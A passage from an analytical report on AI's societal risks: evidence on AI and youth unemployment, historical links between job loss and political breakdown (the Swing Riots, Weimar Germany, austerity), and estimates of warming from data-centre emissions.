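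Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, shrinking the fall from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a fall of 8 points, which is not statistically significant. Perhaps something other than AI is making it harder for graduates to find work. Or perhaps AI mainly does the sort of work that graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. They found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

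Remote work may also have raised unemployment among young graduates. The rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of that rise to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so managers may prefer experienced workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

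Judging by the timing, interest rates, remote work and the end of the hiring boom probably started the slump in junior hiring. With extra adjustments, the decline in the Stanford study only becomes noticeable in 2024, when AI was much better and many more firms were using it, so AI could plausibly have made the slump worse since then. Nobody has established how much of the slump AI caused.

### From capability to job loss

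Figures from 2022 to 2026 may be of limited use for predicting 2028, because AI is improving quickly. METR, which tests AI mostly on software tasks, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In November 2026, it reported that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI in December could handle tasks almost three times as long as in June, when the Stanford data end.

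So far, though, employment has changed far more slowly than AI capability. METR's rate implies that task length increased eightfold between July 2025 and June 2026, while the Stanford gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19%.

The difference is mostly a matter of adoption. As a rough approximation,

work done by AI = share of tasks it could do × share of firms using it × share of those tasks they hand over

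The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of American firms use AI. The share of workers who use it is higher, at over 40%, partly because large firms have adopted it faster. But SIEPR notes that even firms with AI usually confine it to one or two departments or use it only occasionally. Suppose AI could do half of all tasks, 20% of firms use it, and those firms use it for a tenth of the tasks it could do. AI then does 1% of the work. If 80% of firms used it for half of the tasks it could do, it would do 20% of the work, even if the models never improved.

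Low unemployment today therefore mainly reflects how little work firms have handed to AI, and doesn't show what would happen if they handed over much more. That could still take a long time. Companies spent heavily on personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic benefits didn't appear until the late 1990s, because firms first had to buy new software, retrain staff and reorganise. AI might spread faster, since it runs on computers that firms already own.

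Job losses may also come in bursts. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly around recessions, when firms had to cut costs anyway. If AI follows that pattern, employment could hold steady for several years and then drop suddenly.

### How fast jobs would have to disappear

The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, but the decline took a century, and many farmers' children chose other work. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated far fewer jobs. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated the loss at 2 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011. Those losses did lasting damage because the factories were concentrated in particular towns, many of which still hadn't recovered a decade later.

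Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, expect faster change than either. They estimate that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next ten years. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of these workers could switch with little or no retraining.

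The table compares these episodes with two of the more extreme predictions. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so the rate is how fast unemployment would have to rise from 4% to reach 10% or 20% by then.

| Change | Period | Share of US workers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of farm work | 1900–2000 | 0.4% |
| Jobs lost to Chinese imports | 1999–2011 | 0.1–0.15% |
| Fall in white-collar jobs | since April 2023 | 0.1% |
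| All 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs | since April 2023 | 0.3% |
| Workers who need a new occupation (Ramírez and colleagues) | next ten years | 0.4–1% |
| Amodei's 10–20% unemployment | to May 2030 | 1.8–4.7% |
| Kasirzadeh's loss of nearly 40% of jobs | 2025–2040 | 2.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Most farm workers and many factory workers found other jobs, whereas Amodei's figure counts only people who are still out of work, so the number of jobs lost would have to be higher than his figure.

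There is no agreed threshold at which unemployment becomes catastrophic, and a high rate isn't enough by itself. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, within Amodei's range, but most of the layoffs were temporary and the rate was below 7% by the end of the year. The argument for catastrophe depends on unemployment reaching perhaps 20% or more in many countries at once, staying there for years, and rising before governments can replace the lost income. In the United States alone, a rise from 4% to 20% would mean about 27 million more unemployed people.

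Any job losses from AI have so far been far too slow to bring unemployment to 10% by May 2030. Even if AI caused all of the missing white-collar jobs, the whole shortfall arose after April 2023, and none of the people affected found other work, losses would have to speed up about sevenfold to reach 10% unemployment by then, and about eighteenfold to reach 20%. Unemployment has recently been falling.

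A hiring freeze probably couldn't produce such numbers. If people work for about 40 years, an occupation that stopped hiring altogether would lose roughly 2.5% of its workers to retirement each year. Across all 32 million white-collar jobs, that is about 800,000 a year, or 0.5% of American workers. Getting near Amodei's range by 2030 would require firms to start dismissing experienced staff in large numbers. The payroll records show no sign of this, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

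## Whether mass unemployment brings down governments

The next claim in the argument is that political order would break down if unemployment reached 20% in many countries and stayed there. That could mean riots, votes for extreme parties, a democracy becoming a dictatorship, or a state losing control of its territory or going to war. Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. A country can have years of riots and remain a democracy, and a dictatorship can still supply its people with electricity and goods. Researchers also know much more about riots and votes than about the collapse of states, partly because riots and elections happen far more often.

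### The threshing-machine riots

The Swing Riots, which Jedlička gives as an example of resistance to technology, are the best-documented case of new machines causing unrest. Between 1830 and 1832, English farm workers and craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking across 45 counties. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, but a horse-powered machine let one worker do the threshing of five.

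*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. That comparison alone doesn't prove machines caused riots, because farmers might have avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil, since early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they hadn't been more prone to unrest before.

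The soil method implies that each recorded machine led to more than six extra incidents. This can't be literally true, since the recorded machines would then have caused more riots than took place. The records probably missed most machines, so each one on the list stands for several others. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. A simpler comparison gives about 0.4 extra incidents per machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

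Machines had only about a third as much effect in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because workers there could leave for other jobs. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The researchers suggest in an LSE blog post that modern societies consider better safety nets and alternative jobs instead of slowing technology down.

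The riots broke out even though unemployment wasn't extreme. In winter it was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The British state survived the riots. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In 1832 Parliament extended the right to vote, and Caprettini and Voth cite research that links this reform to fear of revolution.

### Violence against AI

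Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Nothing on that scale has happened with AI, but there have been some attacks and threats. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set fire to several driverless Waymo taxis during protests against immigration raids. That November, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Prosecutors said that days later a man who had written about AI causing human extinction threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters.

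The apparent motives were immigration policy, local construction and fear of extinction, not lost jobs. The incidents give companies and politicians reason to take security seriously, but they aren't a revolt of the unemployed. Opponents of data centres have had far more effect through local votes. Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but warns that radical ideas can spread quickly even when the grievances behind them grow slowly.

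### Spending cuts and unrest

A government's response to a crisis may matter more than the crisis itself. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when public spending grew. The average was 2.7 in years when governments cut spending by more than 3% of national income, and about four when the cuts were at least 5%. Tax rises had little effect.

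Recessions can cause both budget cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked for cuts that a country's own economy didn't explain. Governments tend to follow their neighbours' past budget policies, and cuts predicted from those policies also led to more unrest.

They estimate that in a country of 10 million people whose economy shrinks by 2%, deepening spending cuts from 1% to 10% of national income raises the expected number of incidents of unrest from 0.1 to 1 a year. If cuts stay at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to 0.27. A government that lost tax revenue to automation would therefore probably face less unrest if it raised taxes on the owners of machines than if it cut benefits.

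The measure is crude because it gives a peaceful demonstration of a hundred people the same weight as an attempted revolution, and it includes only events that one American newspaper chose to cover. Most of the result comes from strikes, riots and demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about whether governments fall.

### Votes for extreme parties

Economic shocks change elections more reliably than they cause revolts. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far right's share of the vote grew by about a third on average, which would take a party from 6% to 8%. The far left didn't gain as much. Street protests more than doubled, and governments had smaller majorities, which made it harder to pass laws to deal with the crisis.

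Most of these effects disappeared within ten years, and they were much weaker after recessions without a banking crisis, even severe ones. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a banking crisis as the result of bad policy and favouritism, whereas they may excuse a recession caused by a war or a rise in oil prices. If so, the reaction to AI layoffs would depend partly on whom people blamed, as Jedlička also argues. It would also depend on whether workers who lost well-paid jobs stopped repaying their mortgages and set off a financial crisis. The effects of automation might last longer than ten years, because the earlier shocks ended and automation might not.

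Two studies look more directly at lost jobs. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) examined industrial robots and voting in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from age, sex, education and the jobs that similar people in the region used to have. This method includes people who never got the factory job they would once have had, so it is a useful comparison for graduates firms no longer hire. To separate the effect of robots from local economic troubles, the researchers used the pace at which other countries adopted robots.

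*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021) reports that people with high exposure to robot adoption (the 75th percentile) were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with low exposure (the 25th percentile). The gap is large, since the radical right's average support was about 5%. It remained after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and other known reasons for supporting such parties.

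Left-wing parties didn't gain from automation, even though workers at risk from it tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest this was because many voters no longer believed promises of compensation, trade unions had weakened, and economic distress made some people more hostile to immigrants. Voters who lose their jobs may therefore elect parties with other priorities instead of demanding the benefits that would help them.

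In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues compared US areas whose industries faced more or less competition from Chinese imports. They counted only import growth that came from changes in China, not in American demand. Between 2002 and 2010, a heavily exposed area became about 15 percentage points more likely than a lightly exposed one to elect a conservative Republican to Congress. Moderate Democrats lost the most. In areas where most people weren't white, liberal Democrats gained instead.

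The effect on presidential elections was much smaller, about one percentage point in favour of the Republican candidate in both 2008 and 2016. But the 2016 election was so close that Autor and colleagues calculate Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and the presidency if Chinese competition had grown half as much. They present this as a hypothetical exercise, and they call their evidence for a political realignment "strong though not definitive".

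These shocks were slow and small compared with a rise in unemployment to 20%, so AI could plausibly change election results long before it caused mass unemployment. But a change of ruling party is how a democracy is supposed to respond to discontent, and it becomes a breakdown only if the winners stop the next election from being free.

### Why German democracy fell and others survived

In the early 1930s, Germany and the United States had similarly extreme unemployment but very different political outcomes. Six million Germans were out of work in early 1932. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. American voters replaced Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, and the US constitution remained in force.

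Unemployed workers were more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis, so the link between unemployment and the Nazi vote was less direct than it seems. The Nazis did especially well among Protestant farmers, shopkeepers and other self-employed people, many of whom feared losing what they had. Together, the two parties won just over half the vote in July 1932, which left the parties that supported democracy without a majority in parliament.

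Germany introduced national unemployment insurance in 1927, eight years before the United States, but it wasn't enough to save the republic. The last government with a stable parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 because its parties couldn't agree on how to pay for the insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, used emergency decrees to cut wages, pensions and benefits as unemployment rose sharply. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues later found that the Nazi vote rose more in districts where the cuts were deeper. Roosevelt, by contrast, launched large relief and public works programmes from 1933.

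Yet Roosevelt's spending can't be the whole explanation, because American democracy had already survived more than three years of depression with little federal help. The US constitution was over 140 years old, while the German republic was 13 and had faced five attempts to overthrow it in 1923 alone, as Ponticelli and Voth point out. Many of its judges, army officers and landowners had never accepted it. Conservative politicians persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg that they could control the Nazis, and he appointed Hitler chancellor, though Hitler had never won a majority in a free election.

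Greece and Spain had comparable unemployment after 2010, and both remained democracies. Greek unemployment stayed above 20% for about six years, while the economy shrank by a quarter. There were general strikes and riots in Athens, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won 7% of the vote in 2012. It never came close to power, and in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. In Spain, a new left-wing party, Podemos, grew partly out of mass protests and later joined a coalition government.

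| Country | Peak unemployment (approximate) | Age of the democracy | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30% (1932) | 13 years | Cuts to wages and benefits | Dictatorship |
| United States | 25% (1933) | Over 140 years | Little federal help at first, then relief and public works | Change of ruling party |
| Greece | 28% (2013) | 39 years | Deep cuts, with foreign loans | Democracy survived |
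| Spain | 26% (2013) | 36 years | Cuts, with a larger benefit system | Democracy survived |

Greek democracy survived some of the deepest cuts in modern Europe, which is evidence against the idea that austerity alone destroys democracies. Ordinary unemployment benefits ended after a year at most, but many families lived on a grandparent's pension, and hundreds of thousands of people found work abroad. Loans from other European countries kept the state running. The army had also stayed out of politics since the dictatorship fell in 1974.

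High unemployment has lasted much longer in South Africa, where the official rate has been above 20% for most of this century. Riots in July 2021 killed more than 300 people. Still, the country holds free elections, and when the governing party lost its majority in 2024, it formed a coalition. The state pays cash grants to more than a third of the population, which may help explain why such high unemployment hasn't led to a wider revolt.

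We can't tell from a handful of countries how much each of these differences mattered. But their experience shows that even several years of 25–30% unemployment isn't enough by itself to end a democracy. The danger seems greatest where the democracy is young, powerful people want to end it, and the government cuts support as need grows.

### State failure and war

The best-known attempt to predict political collapse comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied civil wars, genocides, sudden losses of democracy and collapses of central authority between 1955 and 2003. They compared conditions two years before the start of 117 such crises with conditions in 351 cases, from the same regions and years, where the country stayed stable. Their model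 distinguished the two groups with over 80% accuracy.

A model by Goldstone and colleagues forecasts political instability from only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority. Unemployment isn't one of them. The researchers conclude that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions do.

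This is fairly weak evidence against a simple link from unemployment to state failure. The model was built to forecast, so it could leave out a real cause that added little accuracy to the other four variables. Infant mortality also partly reflects poverty. Official unemployment figures miss most of the hardship in poor countries, where most of these crises happened, so they would be a weak predictor there even if lost work mattered a great deal.

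The type of government was the strongest predictor of instability. The most unstable countries were partial democracies divided into hostile blocs that refused to compromise. Their estimated odds of a crisis were about 37 times those of a full dictatorship and about 14 times those of a full democracy. Unemployment could therefore matter indirectly, by helping to turn a stable democracy into a polarised and only partly free one, which would sharply raise the risk of civil war. The evidence from American areas exposed to Chinese imports makes the polarisation plausible, but those areas remained democratic.

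*The Future is a Moving Target* (2024) reassesses the model and finds that its predictions became less accurate after the period its creators had tested it on. The causes of instability may change over time, so a model built on twentieth-century data could miss new ones.

The model also doesn't cover wars between states. Statistical studies have found no consistent support for the common theory that leaders start wars to distract people from trouble at home. The standard example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and growing protests. But the political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, perhaps because they couldn't risk a defeat.

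More worryingly, an economic crisis can bring people who already want a war to power, through elections or coups. Without the Depression, the Nazis might have remained a fringe party, so mass unemployment was probably one of the causes of the Second World War, together with Germany's defeat in the First World War, its weak constitution and the decisions of a few politicians. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, close to 3% of the world's population. That makes it a global catastrophe under the 10-million threshold, but not under the stricter threshold of a tenth of humanity.

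This is the strongest historical argument for treating unemployment as a risk factor, but it is a single case, and most countries with high unemployment in the 1930s didn't start a war. A similar sequence today could involve nuclear weapons, which would make the consequences much worse even if the sequence were no more likely.

### What could be different with AI

The people who lost work to threshing machines were poor and lived in scattered villages, whereas AI may affect many educated people in large cities. Research on revolutions described by Goldstone and colleagues suggests that this could matter, because most states have discontented citizens and far more military power than any rebels, so revolts tend to succeed only when the elite is divided. Unemployed lawyers and civil servants are closer to that elite than farm labourers were, and they live nearer to the seat of government. If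 they are also better at organising, as Jedlička suggests, the result might be reform instead of revolt. The studies of robots and imports are of little help here, because those shocks mainly hurt people without degrees.

However, educated workers might have far fewer places to go if AI took over office work in every major city at roughly the same time. In earlier disruptions, a labourer near Manchester could look for work in a mill, and an unemployed Greek engineer could move to Germany. Countries would also find it harder to rescue one another. The closest precedent is the Great Depression, when democracy fell in several countries but survived in others, including Britain and Sweden. When the pandemic hit countries simultaneously in 2020, many rich ones borrowed heavily to support their workers, but poorer ones could afford much less.

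AI could also make the economy richer while destroying jobs, unlike the Depression. Threshing machines did this on a small scale. They raised landowners' profits, but labourers still rioted because they received too small a share. Italo Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, says that firms using robots are successful and so, at least in principle, produce the money to help those who lose out. If governments could tax those firms, they would have less reason to cut benefits than Brüning or the Greek government had.

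Surveillance and automated policing could make all these precedents less useful. Ponticelli and Voth found that spending cuts led to unrest in democracies but had little effect in more autocratic countries. The effect was stronger where more people had telephones, which make it easier to organise. AI could instead reduce unrest if governments used it to stop protests before they started, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine. Jedlička notes, however, that surveillance may give people another reason to protest.

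If such methods worked, mass unemployment would be less likely to end in riots or a failed state, but a dictatorship would be harder to remove. Peaceful reform could become less likely too. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 partly because it feared a revolution, and a government that could prevent any revolt would have less reason to make concessions.

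## How much warming data centres could cause

Data centres could do harm even if nobody lost a job to AI. They run day and night on electricity, and much of the world's electricity still comes from burning coal and gas, which releases carbon dioxide that warms the planet for centuries. We can largely calculate whether these emissions could cause a catastrophe, though some of the numbers are uncertain.

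### The case for alarm

Environmental groups make the strongest case for concern, beginning with gas. The Sierra Club, a campaign group, says American utilities plan more than 550 new gas-fired power plants (Newsroom America, *Sierra Club Warns Gas-Powered Data Centers Could Erase Years of Climate Progress*, 2026). It also says that gas plants planned for data centres could push emissions from American power stations to their highest level since 2011 (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Sierra Club report says data center boom threatens 15 years*, 2026). In Louisiana, one utility raised its number of planned gas plants from three to ten as Meta expanded its plans for a data centre there. Meta's emissions rose by 45% in a year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports AI data center boom* (2026).

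A gas plant can run for 30 or 40 years, so plants that companies order now could still be emitting in the 2060s. Martos (2026), who tracks gas projects for the research group Global Energy Monitor, warns that the projects that go ahead are "locking in emissions". She counts 189 gigawatts (GW) of gas power in development specifically for American data centres, almost twice as much as six months earlier. One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 American homes. Nearly half of the 189 GW would come from engines and simple turbines, which are available sooner than the most efficient kind of gas plant but emit more for the same amount of electricity.

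Day and Chediak (2026) estimate in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that 99 of the proposed plants, with a total capacity of 126 GW, would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at typical rates of use. The American power industry emitted 1,485 million tonnes in 2025.

Building and equipping data centres causes emissions on top of those from the electricity they use. Factories use a lot of energy to make chips, and the buildings contain a great deal of steel and concrete. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by 29% since 2020, mainly because it had been building and equipping data centres.

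AI can also help companies extract more oil. Holly and Will Alpine, who left Microsoft over its work for oil companies, argue that technology firms should count the emissions this makes possible. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil said that cloud computing and data analysis could raise output from one American oilfield by up to 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil releases about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so about 22 similar deals would match the emissions from all the electricity data centres now use. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers.

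The last part of the case is that better technology may not help. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford apply the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), and the figures so far fit it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task needs a tenth of the energy and the total still rises by half, people must be asking for 15 times as many tasks, or for much harder ones. Both seem to be happening. The number of users roughly tripled in a year, and making a video or running an AI agent can take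 hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

This is a good reason not to count on efficiency to bring the total down. It doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since people might have wanted far more from AI anyway as the models improved.

### What the International Energy Agency expects

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the roughly 28,200 TWh used worldwide. Their use grew by 17% that year, while the world's grew by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

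That increase of 465 TWh is large, but it would be roughly a twelfth of the growth in total electricity use. The agency forecasts that total use will grow by about 5,400 TWh over the same five years, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Most of the other growth would come from factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

Data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes in 2025, compared with 41.6 billion tonnes from all human activities in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Data centres' share was 0.4%. The agency expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, some 2% of all emissions from electricity.

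These forecasts have been rising. In April 2025 the agency expected 300 million tonnes in 2035, and a year later it expected 350 million. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects a 70% rise in emissions by 2030, with electricity use reaching about 1,000 TWh. If the starting point is 180 million tonnes, emissions would be a little over 300 million in 2030. By 2030, gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal nearly half of that for Chinese AI data centres, while renewables should supply about 70% in the European Union.

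The agency also published a higher scenario in 2025, in which people take up AI faster and efficiency improves more slowly. In that scenario, data centres would use 1,720 TWh in 2035, according to Energy Digital's *IEA*, and emit up to 500 million tonnes, according to RiEnergia. In its 2026 update, the agency says shortages of chips and electrical equipment have made very fast growth less likely before 2030, but growth after 2030 could be higher than it previously thought.

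These forecasts mostly assume that developers won't build many of the gas plants they have planned. The 126 GW in Day and Chediak's analysis could generate about 660 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Historically, only about 30% of proposed American gas plants have reached operation. Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks the industry, expects 20–25% this time, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). The IEA's satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects. The agency expects on-site gas to supply data centres with 15–27 GW by 2030.

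The agency's emissions figures cover electricity but not chip manufacturing or building construction. Google has estimated that electricity accounts for more than 70% of the lifetime emissions of its AI chips, so including manufacturing might raise the electricity figure by up to about 40%, and construction would add more. Together, they could raise the total from 350 million tonnes to more than 500 million.

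### From tonnes to degrees

Carbon dioxide has a convenient property: each tonne causes about the same amount of warming, whenever people emit it. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans also absorb less of it, and the two effects roughly cancel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, puts the best estimate at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. So

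warming = total emissions × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes

If data centres emitted 0.35 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 25 years, the total would be 8.75 billion tonnes, which would cause about 0.004°C of warming. The world emits that much CO2 in 11 weeks.

The table shows the same calculation under less favourable assumptions. In the third row, emissions start at their 2025 level and grow by 17% a year, as electricity use did in 2025, with no shift to cleaner power.

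| Emissions from data centres over 25 years | Total (billion tonnes) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion tonnes a year (IEA's 2035 forecast) | 8.75 | 0.004°C |
| 0.5 billion tonnes a year (IEA's higher scenario) | 12.5 | 0.006°C |
| 0.18 billion tonnes at first, growing by 17% a year | 53 | 0.02°C |
| 3.5 billion tonnes a year (ten times the forecast) | 87.5 | 0.04°C |

If data centres emitted ten times as much as forecast, they would emit slightly more than India does now, and the warming would still be only 0.04°C. Scientific estimates range from about 0.27°C to 0.63°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and even the highest would put the tenfold case at 0.055°C. Gas plants also cause some warming through methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. If 2.5% of the gas escaped, the leaks would add about a quarter to the warming from burning it, measured over a century.

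The gas plants would also add little to global warming. If developers built all 99 plants in Day and Chediak's analysis and ran them for 30 years, the plants would emit about 9.5 billion tonnes and warm the world by 0.004°C. Raising emissions from American power stations by a fifth would still be a serious failure of climate policy.

Even a few thousandths of a degree of warming can kill people, because it affects the whole world. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, 8.75 billion tonnes would cause about two million deaths. The true number is probably well below that, but even hundreds of thousands of early deaths would be a serious harm. Bressler's estimate assumes that the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and emissions from the 2040s would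 have less time to do harm before then.

In the tenfold case, the same calculation gives almost 20 million deaths, above the 10-million threshold for a global catastrophe that RAND quotes. But these deaths would be spread over most of a century, and nothing in the calculation suggests that states or food supplies would fail.

### If growth never slowed

The strongest objection to these sums is that they stop after 25 years, when exponential growth does most of its work late. At 17% a year, data centres would use as much electricity in about 26 years as the whole world did in 2025:

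485 TWh × 1.17²⁶ ≈ 28,700 TWh

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. At that rate, it would take 36 years. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh in 2030 implies growth of 14% a year, which would shorten that to 30 years.

If all this electricity were as carbon-intensive as the electricity data centres use today, generating it would release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. One year of these emissions would cause more warming than the 25 years of forecast emissions in the first row of the table, and 50 years would add more than 0.2°C. That is enough to matter for climate change, so it is important to know whether the growth could happen.

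Several things would slow this growth. Data centres already face shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and transformers, long waits for grid connections, and opposition from local residents. Companies could eventually overcome all of these, but money is a harder limit. Using 28,200 TWh a year means running about 3,200 GW of data centres around the clock. Each gigawatt, including the AI chips, costs about $40 billion to build today, so the total would be about $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Owners would also have to replace the chips every few years. Five large technology companies spent just over $400 billion on investment of all kinds in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. They can't keep raising spending at that pace unless their customers pay them far more.

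AI that did a large share of the world's work could earn that kind of money. Robots that built power stations and chip factories would also remove many of the physical limits, and output in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios grows up to ten times as fast as usual. So data centres could need more electricity than the world generates today, but most likely in the period of AGI or later, when AI had already transformed the economy. Growth on that scale is hard to reach with systems much like today's.

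Such a world could also run on solar panels and batteries instead of gas. They are quick to build and have become much cheaper, and a company buying thousands of gigawatts would have strong reasons to make them cheaper still. But it might use fossil fuels if they were faster to get. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, but some are also building gas plants because they can't wait for power from the grid.

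Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which would warm the planet slightly even if the electricity came from a source with no emissions. 28,200 TWh a year spread over the Earth's surface comes to about 0.006 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases and other pollutants that people have added to the air trap nearly 3 watts per square metre. The waste heat from the computers would therefore raise the average temperature by only about 0.005°C, though heat from the power stations could double that.

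For waste heat to reach 1 watt per square metre, data centres would have to use about 25 times as much energy as humanity now gets from all sources. If their energy use grew by 17% a year from 2025, that would happen around 2083. Waste heat does limit how far energy use can grow, but it is unrealistic to assume that 17% growth would continue for 58 years.

### Energy that AI adds and saves elsewhere

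AI could easily add more emissions through its effect on the rest of the economy than through its own data centres. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more goods, travel and heating. The IEA estimates that this could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. Energy use now releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so with the same mix of fuels the increase would be 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, up to four times the emissions the agency forecasts from data centres. Twenty-five years at the top of that range would cause about 0.02°C of warming.

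AI can also save energy. It can adjust a building's temperature to the number of people inside, plan shorter routes for lorries, or spot a fault in a factory before it wastes fuel. The agency thinks well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy consumers and businesses use. In its 2025 report, it estimated that widespread use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, nearly five times what it then expected data centres to emit, according to OGN News' *Digital Transformation*.

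The emissions AI could add and the emissions it could save are of similar size, and nobody knows which will be larger, so the two figures don't show that AI is good for the climate. The extra demand follows more or less automatically from growth, whereas the savings require thousands of firms to install new systems, and the agency's own survey of energy companies found that many lack the skills. Jevons's argument applies here too, since a firm that spends less on energy can afford to produce more. The savings figure also excludes the effect of oil companies using the same tools to pump more oil.

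The estimate that energy demand would rise by 1–4% also assumes fairly modest growth, mainly in office-based services in rich countries. If the world economy grew by 10% a year, as Amodei imagines, it would be 2.6 times as large in ten years. The estimate would then be far too low, although a much richer world could also afford to replace its coal plants sooner.

### How much warming would endanger civilisation?

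The world is about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. *IEA* (Evans 2026), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the International Energy Agency's latest outlook shows warming reaching at least 2.4°C this century.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists have neglected the chance of much worse outcomes. They were particularly concerned about warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and about damage that spreads from one system to another, as when a failed harvest pushes up food prices and worsens a conflict. They estimated that in a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, two billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. Few people live in such heat now, and most of them are in the Sahara or on the Gulf coast.

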